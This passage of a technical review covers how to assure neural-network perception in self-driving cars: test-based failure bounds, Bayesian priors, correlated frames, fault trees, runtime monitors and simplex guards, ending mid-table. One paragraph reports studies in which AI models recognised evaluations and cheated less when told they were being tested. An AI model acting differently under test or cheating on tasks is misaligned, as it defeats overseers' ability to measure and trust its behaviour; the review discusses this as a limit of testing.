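The 99.99% confidence is calculated with a formula that accounts for sampling error only for the measured inputs. For the other inputs, Kläs and colleagues ask experts for estimates pessimistic enough to match that confidence, but hardly any expert has a record showing that their estimates hold 9,999 times in 10,000. The result is sensitive to these estimates. If the component is outside its intended conditions 0.2% of the time instead of 0.05%, it can't meet the target without the GPS check, even with a perfect detector. All the values are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet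 applied the method to a real system.

Even so, the calculation is more useful than a test result alone because it shows how much of the target each weakness uses up. A team can see, for example, that correcting labels would help more than collecting another 100,000 images.

The stop-sign test also counts only one kind of failure. A detector that sees stop signs where there are none can make a car brake suddenly in moving traffic, so this kind of failure needs its own target and its own images. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records don't distinguish the two kinds. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. A coarser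 log would record only that four failures occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious reading of that log can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Even with a detailed log, someone has to decide which interventions were necessary. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in a simulation, and the answer then depends on how well the simulation models other drivers. Testers face a difficulty similar to Salay and Czarnecki's in specifying a pedestrian, because they also have to specify what the right decision would have been. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about these judgements out of their model.

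### Using confidence from development

The bounds so far do not use anything the team knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Assessors often use a mathematically convenient distribution instead. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, which is dangerous when a test produces few or no failures, because the prior then strongly affects the result.

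Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

Call the prior confidence *θ* and the rate it refers to *ε*, and suppose the team wants to claim a weaker bound *p*. After *n* tests without a failure, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, since this is the acceptable failure rate that makes a clean run least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where a component is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. The confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

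*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *C*)*θ*)] / ln[(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *p*)]

Zhao and colleagues consider a robot or vehicle with an *ε* of one in 10,000 and a claim of one in 1,000. For 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers of tests, compared with 2,995 by the classical method:

| Prior confidence in one in 10,000 | Tests without a failure needed to claim one in 1,000 |
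|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

Their figures for fatal crashes follow the same pattern, with 69 million miles needed at 90% prior confidence, 476 million at 10% and 275 million by the classical method. The method can therefore require more or less testing than the classical one. It also requires many tests when the claim is close to *ε*. With 90% prior confidence, claiming 1.1 in 10,000 takes about 75,000 tests, against 27,000 classically. No amount of testing supports a claim better than *ε*, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better.

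*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method in ready-made safety arguments and notes that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible.

### When the prior is wrong

The prior alone reduces the number of tests from 2,995 to 830, so the shorter test offers less protection if the prior is mistaken. A component that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests but a 44% chance of passing 830. One that fails twice as often still has a 19% chance of passing the shorter test. If the evidence from development justified only 50% confidence, passing all 830 tests would raise the assessor's confidence to 68% rather than 95%. If it justified only 10%, passing would raise confidence to 19%.

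A failure during the test may expose the mistake, and the method then requires much more testing. Zhao and colleagues' version also requires the assessor to specify the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. If this is one in a million, the team with 90% prior confidence needs about 7,700 tests after a single failure instead of 830, while the classical requirement rises only from 2,995 to about 4,700. This happens because the worst prior now places all the good components at one in a million, and a component that good is very unlikely to fail during the test. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples with 43 failures, their method required about 16 times as much evidence as the classical one. It is therefore better suited to a backup system that should never fail its tests than to a stop-sign detector that misses a hundred images.

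That is roughly how Zhao and colleagues expect people to use it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the prior could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem conventionally, and the assessor can ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults. Simulated driving could add to the confidence. But estimating that fraction requires the record of past projects that Littlewood and Strigini found missing, and the 2019 paper calls the problem of justifying strong enough priors for autonomous vehicles unsolved. The 90% in the example is an assumption, and it is hard to see at present what would justify it for a neural network on its own.

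Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of observations and statistical model. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and according to the 2020 paper, using one in place of the other leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 and sees 2,000 tests without a failure. The prior that is worst for the expected failure rate puts the remaining 50% at about 0.00075. Using that prior to judge a bound of 0.001 would give 100% confidence, since every rate it allows is below the bound, whereas the correct conservative figure is 86%.

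### Independent tests

Every formula above treats the tests as independent, but consecutive video frames are not, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, which is too little to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

Suppose the 30,000 frames show 1,000 pedestrians for 30 frames each. If the detector always sees or misses a given pedestrian in all 30 frames, the team has run only 1,000 independent tests. A result with no misses then supports a bound of 0.3% instead of 0.01%. When the results for a pedestrian are only partly correlated, statisticians often divide the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per pedestrian and *ρ* is the correlation between detection results in those frames. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 30,000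 frames are equivalent to about 1,900 independent tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons why failures cluster even in conventional software. A system's inputs may drift into a region where it fails and stay there for a while, as when a car drives into fog. A failure may also corrupt the system's internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult. They model this clustering by adding the probability that one failure follows another.

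Under this model, a long run without failures can be misleading. A component that fails on 1% of frames, in bursts that last 1,000 frames on average, has a 73% chance of getting through 30,000 consecutive frames without a failure, because the chance that a new burst begins after a correct frame is only about one in 99,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of such a run would be practically zero.

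Salako and Zhao also found that testing can be futile for an assessor who doubts independence and starts with too little confidence. Beyond some point, further success makes the assessor less confident. Even a component that meets its target should fail occasionally, so a very long run without failures is better explained by failures that come in rare but long bursts. In some of their scenarios, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none. They also found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but Salako and Muhammad, citing this line of work, note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

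The usual remedy is to count encounters instead of frames, scoring each pedestrian or stop sign once, and to draw the encounters from many places and days. This makes the independence assumption more plausible, although results for two pedestrians in the same fog are still correlated. It also makes the test set much smaller. If each sign in the stop-sign example appeared in ten images, the 100,000 images would represent 10,000 encounters.

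### A representative sample

The test data must also resemble real use. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 0.1% of signs in ordinary conditions and 2% on rainy nights. Rainy nights account for 10% of the signs the car meets but only 1% of the test images. The detector misses about 119 of 100,000 test images and passes Kläs and colleagues' basic test, which allows up to 148. On the road it misses 0.29% of signs, which exceeds the target of 0.2%. Testing on a million images in the same proportions would make the team more certain of the wrong figure, because the confidence level accounts for the sample's size but not for where it came from.

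*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that nobody can fully know the true distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car. A measured failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of samples, so every sampled input counts as equally likely. Burton regards this rate as a proxy for the real one and would support it with evidence about what causes the errors and how well other measures contain them.

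Teams can reduce the problem by sampling test images at random from normal journeys, or by weighting each kind of input by its frequency in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses an operational profile for this weighting. Neither method helps with conditions missing from the recorded journeys. Kläs and colleagues list representativeness as an assumption that needs its own evidence, but their formula has no term for it. An error in that assumption can easily be larger than all the terms in the formula.

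Tests of general-purpose AI models can also be unrepresentative because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from the AI company Anthropic for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect. Adding a line that told a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, that it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7% on a task designed to tempt it. peralice calls the work tentative, and the previous version's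 rate hardly changed. A stop-sign detector that processes one image at a time gives the same answer to the same image in a laboratory and on the road. But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it appears to be under test, more tests of the same kind can't reveal how it behaves in use. Monitoring the model in use may not reveal this either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models before release, reports that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening.

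### Fresh data and a fixed model

A 5% chance of accepting a bad detector applies to one attempt. If a team tries 20 bad versions on separate test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the versions share a test set, the chance depends on how similar they are, but it can still be far above 5%. Choosing the best of 20 versions by test score therefore makes the chosen version look better than it is.

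If the team records its attempts, it can correct for repeated testing. Dividing the permitted 5% by 20 attempts gives 0.25% for each, which raises the requirement for a claim of one in 10,000 from 30,000 tests to about 60,000. The correction is valid as long as developers learn only that a version has failed and stop once one passes. It is no longer valid if they see which images caused the failures and adjust the detector to handle them. They then need new test data, which is why, under AMLAS, a separate team keeps the verification data hidden. An assessor can't tell from a test score how many versions came before it, so even this statistical claim needs a reliable record of the development process.

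The result also applies to one fixed model, and an assessor can extend it to a retrained detector only with some reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how much testing the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is of this. If the assessor is certain, all the earlier evidence counts. With 99% confidence, the new version needs some further testing. With 80%, it needs more than twice as much testing as the old version did, because the assessor's direct confidence in the old version's design does not extend to the new one.

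## From component errors to system risk

Statistical testing bounds how often a detector fails per image or per encounter, whereas a safety target usually limits how often people get hurt, for instance per hour of driving. A detector that misses a third of the people in a set of street photographs may do little harm if nearly all of them are far away on the pavement, while one that misses only one in a thousand may be dangerous if those are the people who cross in front of the car at night. To estimate risk from an error rate, engineers need to know in which situations the detector fails, how often the car meets them, how long each failure lasts and how the rest of the system responds.

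### Weighting failure rates by situation

The basic calculation divides the operational design domain into situations and measures the failure rate in each. If situation *i* accounts for a share *wᵢ* of all encounters and the detector fails in a fraction *λᵢ* of them, the overall failure probability is

*λ* = Σ *wᵢλᵢ*

The shares *wᵢ* are the operational profile. With invented numbers for a pedestrian detector:

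| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dry night | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Rainy night | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00068 |

Rainy nights account for 1% of the encounters and 74% of the failures. In a wetter city, where rainy nights account for 5% of encounters and the other two conditions for 86% and 9%, the same detector's probability of failure is about 0.0027, four times as high.

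The most important rate is also the hardest to measure. A random sample of 10,000 encounters from the first city would include about 100 on rainy nights, with perhaps five failures among them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps this kind of uncertainty visible. They intend it for components that run in shadow mode, which means that the component processes real data without influencing the vehicle. For each situation, CUBICS counts successes *r* and failures *s* and converts them into three numbers that add up to one:

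- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, so a situation without data starts at 50%. If the car estimates an 80% chance of rain, a miss adds 0.8 failures to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates and stayed more uncertain in the rare situations. That confirms the arithmetic, but the simulation satisfied all the method's assumptions. They then applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 road images from a public dataset:

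| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the result for fog. That result rests on only 22 people, some of whom may appear in the same image. Even if we treat them as independent, the usual 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, so the weakness is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

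When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they got the same 65.3% as the pooled estimate, with 21 times the uncertainty. The figures agree because the situation shares matched those in the images, and weighting each situation by its share of a dataset reproduces that dataset's average. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either figure holds on the road. The weighting changes the result only when the shares come from somewhere else. For example, people in fog at dawn or dusk make up 0.09% of this dataset. If a car met 10% of its pedestrians in those conditions, the detection rate would be about 61%.

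The method also can't make up for missing data. The dataset contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For that situation, CUBICS estimates a detection rate of 33%, which mostly reflects the 50% starting point, with an uncertainty of 0.67. A realistic operational design domain would have a great many such cells. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that failures may cluster within a situation (around dark clothing at night, for instance), that the method counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as a close one, and that the total leaves out situations nobody listed.

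### Cells small enough to share one right answer

Dong and colleagues use the same weighted sum with a much finer partition. Their reliability model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, in four steps:

1. Estimate from labelled data how close together two inputs with different correct labels can be, and make the cells smaller than that. All inputs in a cell should then share one correct label.
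2. Estimate the probability of each cell from how densely the recorded data lie around it.
3. Draw random inputs inside each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. This is the robustness estimate.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

They demonstrated the model on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The network's error on the test set was 1.8%. Averaging the error equally over all cells gave 0.30%, and weighting the cells by the operational profile gave 0.49%. The weighted figure is higher because the network errs mostly near the boundary between the two classes, and on this dataset the boundary runs through the part of the square where points are densest.

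An image has far too many possible cells for this. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of neighbourhoods. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images altered to mislead it:

| Network | Test error | Failure probability under the model |
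|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two columns rank the networks in opposite order, so a team that chose by test error would pick the network with three times the estimated failure probability.

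Whether that would be a mistake depends on what disturbs the images during operation. The model assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, which for the photographs means changing every pixel at random by up to a tenth of its range. Real disturbances, such as a change in lighting, look different. If the camera seldom produces random noise that strong, the test error may be the better guide. The figures for digits may instead be too low, since they are 50 and 120 times lower than the test errors. The model uses reconstructed images that keep only the main features, and these may be easier to classify than the originals.

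One of the seven assumptions Dong and colleagues list is that the network's majority answer is correct in any cell without labelled data. These are the cells where an assessor most needs help, yet a network that is consistently wrong in one of them is scored as making no errors there. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption fails wherever the network does worse than guessing, and suggest paying people to label more data.

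Dong and colleagues checked the model against an independent estimate in one case, a decision-support tool for hospitals treating cancer patients with COVID-19. The model's result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples, but the tool has only 11 inputs, so the check provides little evidence about images. On a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for one-way signs to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that losing this much accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. Adversarial training had improved the estimated reliability of an underwater vehicle's detector.

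### From a missed object to a hazard

Engineers connect component failures to hazards with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

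Dong and colleagues built a fault tree for the underwater vehicle, which inspects pipelines and cables and has to keep a safe distance from them. They went through the data flows between its parts and asked what would happen if each value were late, wrong or missing. A wrong value from the object detector, for example, could lead to erratic navigation and a collision. They arranged these chains of events into a tree with "loss of a safe distance" at the top. Engineers can work backwards from a tolerable probability for that event to the failure rate they can allow the detector. But there was no agreed probability to start from. Dong and colleagues suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators, though they note that hardly anyone has collected it, so the example does not give a probability of collision.

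The multiplication goes wrong if engineers use average rates. Suppose an emergency braking system fails to prevent a collision only when the detector misses the pedestrian and the driver also fails to react. The driver's figures are invented too:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Driver fails to react | Contribution to collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0000009 |
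| Dry night | 9% | 0.001 | 2% | 0.0000018 |
| Rainy night | 1% | 0.05 | 20% | 0.0001 |

The total probability that the detector and the driver both fail is about 0.0001 per encounter. Multiplying their average failure rates, 0.00068 and 0.0128, gives 0.0000087, which is too low by a factor of 12 because both are more likely to fail in rain at night. Engineers avoid this error by evaluating the tree separately for each situation and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. If the car needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, a probability of 0.0001 per encounter means about one collision in ten million hours. The severity of any injuries depends on the speed at impact.

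Aviation's recommended practice puts only hardware failures into the numerical part of a fault tree. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, departs from this by giving a neural network its own failure probability. The network detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. A missing warning counts as a minor hazard because the pilots are also watching for signs, and the rules allow one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses the fault tree to derive from this a maximum failure probability of 0.0002 per taxi operation for the sign detector.

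The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if it appears in at least six. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of missing the sign in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 at *p* = 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives a failure probability of 0.00005. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. Pai says the requirements are too optimistic because the analysis leaves out false detections.

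### Misses that last from frame to frame

This favourable result depends on errors in the 12 images being independent, and they aren't. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the system must detect the sign from no more than 85 m away. Braking takes about 20 m and the pilot's three-second reaction another 46 m, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In so short a time, glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

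Correlated errors weaken any safety mechanism that relies on repeated observations. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 10% of frames and the car is in danger only after five consecutive misses. If misses are independent between frames, the probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual posture, and misses the other 99 in about 9.1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of five consecutive misses is at least 0.01, a thousand times higher. Even if the car were in danger only after 50 consecutive misses, the probability would be almost the same.

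The same thing can happen with the airport signs. If a detector misses 10% of the signs in all 12 of their images and detects the rest in every image, its miss rate is 0.1 per image. It meets the per-image requirement but gives no warning for 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that engineers may still use the formula to set requirements, though not to verify them. This defence is only partly convincing, because the requirements satisfy the limit "by construction" only if the images are independent. The per-image figure is therefore a useful design goal but can't support the safety claim by itself. Another of Pai's requirements protects the aircraft instead, by applying the limit of 0.0002 to the confirmed detection as a whole. Verifying that requirement directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign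 without a failure.

Dong and colleagues avoid correlated frames by counting only the frame in which each object first becomes large enough to recognise. They treat classification, position, detection timing and subsequent tracking as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. They worked out only the classification claim, but a braking system depends on all four. A team can also measure the dangerous event directly by recording the longest run of missed detections for each pedestrian and counting the encounters in which that run was too long for the car to stop.

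### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

So far the inputs have been fixed, as in offline testing, where engineers run a component on recorded data. In closed-loop driving, each output moves the car and so changes what its sensors receive next. If a small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the lane, the next image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the next error may be larger. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) provides an early demonstration, using two driving networks that had similar average errors on recorded data. In simulation, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn.

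For separate detectors, the evidence is more encouraging. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar-based detectors into the same simulated car, left everything else unchanged and drove 36 routes with each. They then correlated each detector's offline scores with its number of collisions and with a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

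| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (detection, position, size, heading and speed) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path caused by detection errors | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Weighting average precision toward nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, presumably because cars mostly hit objects just ahead of them. Surprisingly, the score based on the planned path did worse, although it was meant to capture the errors that matter for driving.

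The experiment favoured offline scores in some ways. Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores from recordings of the same drives in which the collisions happened, whereas a manufacturer would normally use data collected elsewhere. Half of the 16 detectors had received only half their training, which widened the range of quality and made a strong correlation easier to find. All 16 also ran with the same planner, and another planner might react differently to the same errors.

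The correlation was much weaker for end-to-end systems, which have no separate detector to score. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants in the same simulator. Two offline measures of steering error that had looked promising in earlier work correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues point out that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average is a poor guide to emergencies. The usual measures also ignore the surroundings, so drifting a metre to the left counts the same as drifting a metre to the right, even if there is a car on one side.

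Their own measure gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with different neurons switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. The measure's correlation with driving scores reached 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in those scores unexplained. In outdoor trials with a small remote-controlled car, a simple unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted measure did.

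Better offline collision scores can even go with worse driving. *iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 versions of a planner, those with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed-loop simulation. The suggested reason is that recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the planner does, while real drivers react.

The two groups of results probably differ because a detector's output can be checked against a fact, such as where the other car was, while a planner's output is usually compared with what one driver did. Several other choices may have been just as safe. This difference is a reason to keep a separately testable detector where the design allows it. But even a correlation of 0.955 only helps a team choose between detectors. It doesn't provide the collision rate needed for the chosen detector's safety case.

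## Runtime monitors, safety envelopes and formal proofs

If a team can't show that its neural-network detector fails rarely enough, it can try to make the car's safety depend less on the detector. It can monitor the detector while the car is driving, let conventional software overrule it, or prove mathematically that it behaves correctly for every input in a given range.

### Scores and thresholds

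A runtime monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by what they look for. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, for instance by comparing speed, position and weather with fixed limits. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs that the model will get wrong, whether or not they are unusual. Unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a detector may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume and miss one in an ordinary coat.

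The simplest score is the network's own confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its most likely answer, but a network can be confident when it is wrong. *TRIM* (2026) also notes that when a detector misses an object, it may produce no candidate detection, which leaves no confidence value to compare with a threshold.

Other monitors therefore look inside the network. One common score measures how far the outputs of a layer of neurons lie from their usual values:

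*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* lists the neurons' outputs for the new image, *μ* is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single neuron, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the output and the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an output of 16 gives *D* = 3.

A team can also run an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a blurred shape is a pedestrian. If all five give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous, and more training data would not help (aleatoric uncertainty). If two give 95% and three give 20%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests the networks have seen too few similar images (epistemic uncertainty). An ensemble gives no warning when its members make the same mistake, which is likely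 if they learned from the same faulty labels.

Whatever the score, a lower threshold catches more failures and causes more needless alarms. Suppose a detector fails in 100 of 100,000 encounters, and the monitor's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 2 for failures:

| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 90 of 100 | 23,600 |
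| 1.64 | 64 of 100 | 5,000 |
| 2.33 | 37 of 100 | 1,000 |
| 3.09 | 14 of 100 | 100 |

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can still have to raise an alarm in almost a quarter of all encounters to catch 90% of the failures. If a car brakes at every alarm, the false alarms create a risk of rear-end collisions.

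Recent studies of robots use more informative measures, including when the alarm comes. Timing matters for a car too, because an alarm helps only if there is still room to stop. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports the share of failures caught when 5% of successful runs trigger a false alarm, and how far into a failed run the first alarm came. In its comparison on 600 recorded runs, monitors that read the network's internal activations performed best overall. *ReAP* (2026) also scores the timing of the alarm, and counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

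### How much a monitor reduces the failure rate

If a detector fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor catches a share *c* of the failures in time, the rate of uncaught failures is

0.001 × (1 − *c*)

With *c* = 90%, the rate falls tenfold, to one in 10,000. Improving the detector itself that much might take years, which is why monitors are appealing.

However, the team needs separate evidence for the monitor's catch rate, and can claim only a lower confidence bound on it in the safety case, as in Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign calculation. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 test failures, the bound at 95% confidence is about 84%, so the team can claim a sixfold reduction in uncaught failures instead of a tenfold one. Collecting 100 failures from this detector takes about 100,000 encounters.

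The test failures must also resemble those that happen on the road. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of the failures caused by fog but only 20% of those in clear air, where nothing about the image looks unusual. If the team used artificial fog to produce 90% of its test failures, the measured catch rate is 90%. If fog causes only 30% of the failures in traffic, the real catch rate is 43%. This error is especially likely with out-of-distribution monitors, because the easiest way to test them is with obviously strange images.

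### Envelopes enforced by conventional software

A monitor of this kind is itself a statistical component. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, uses conventional software instead. A complex controller runs the system, and a checker switches to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state in which the backup could not keep it safe.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe states are those in which it can still stop:

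distance ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 26 m. Before each action, the checker calculates whether the car would still satisfy the condition afterwards. If not, it rejects the action and brakes. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the general requirements. The system must start in a safe state, and from every safe state the backup must have an action that leads to another safe state. If the checker never approves an unsafe action, the system then stays safe indefinitely.

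The safety argument for a runtime monitor with a backup controller doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Engineers can specify the monitor and the backup completely and develop them under ISO 26262 or DO-178C like other critical software, so the guarantee depends on process-based assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should generally trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They reason that assuring a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and say that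 attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. They would start from the harms a particular system could do, derive how dependable it has to be, and design it so that no single failure causes an accident. They would document the reasoning in an assurance case, for which they had proposed stricter rules in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020).

A runtime guard works well when it can measure what it needs by conventional means. For example, the guard on a drone that must stay inside a fixed area can compare the drone's satellite position with a stored boundary, however the drone plans its route. But the guard in an emergency braking system needs the distance to the pedestrian. If it gets that distance from the learned detector, it can't respond to a pedestrian the detector has missed.

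Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any such system needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. In their 2025 paper, they accept that a perception guard may itself have to use AI, and they ask for checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". Showing that a learned checker is more reliable takes the same statistical testing as for any other learned component. A detector and its guard may also fail together despite their different designs, because some pedestrians may be so hard to see that both miss them. For perception, the systems approach therefore reduces what engineers must show about learned components, but often can't eliminate it.

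### A guard that detects obstacles without learning

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of Bansal's group, gets around the problem by giving the guard an easier task. The guard doesn't recognise pedestrians. It uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to find obstacles of any kind, which is the requirement that Salay and Czarnecki thought engineers could specify completely. Its designers derived a condition under which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

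*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 m, the guard is certain to detect a 90 cm high obstacle from 40 m away, but a 50 cm high obstacle only from 20 m away. With the same braking figures, the car could drive at up to 69 km/h if it had to stop only for the taller obstacle, and up to 46 km/h if it also had to stop for the shorter one.

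The drawback is needless braking. The guard has no lane information, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex reduces such stops by letting the guard use the learned component's lane detection. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. It can also send an obstacle's position to the planner and request a new plan, and it brakes if the new plan is unsafe too.

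Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator with a learned driving network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
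| Learned network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
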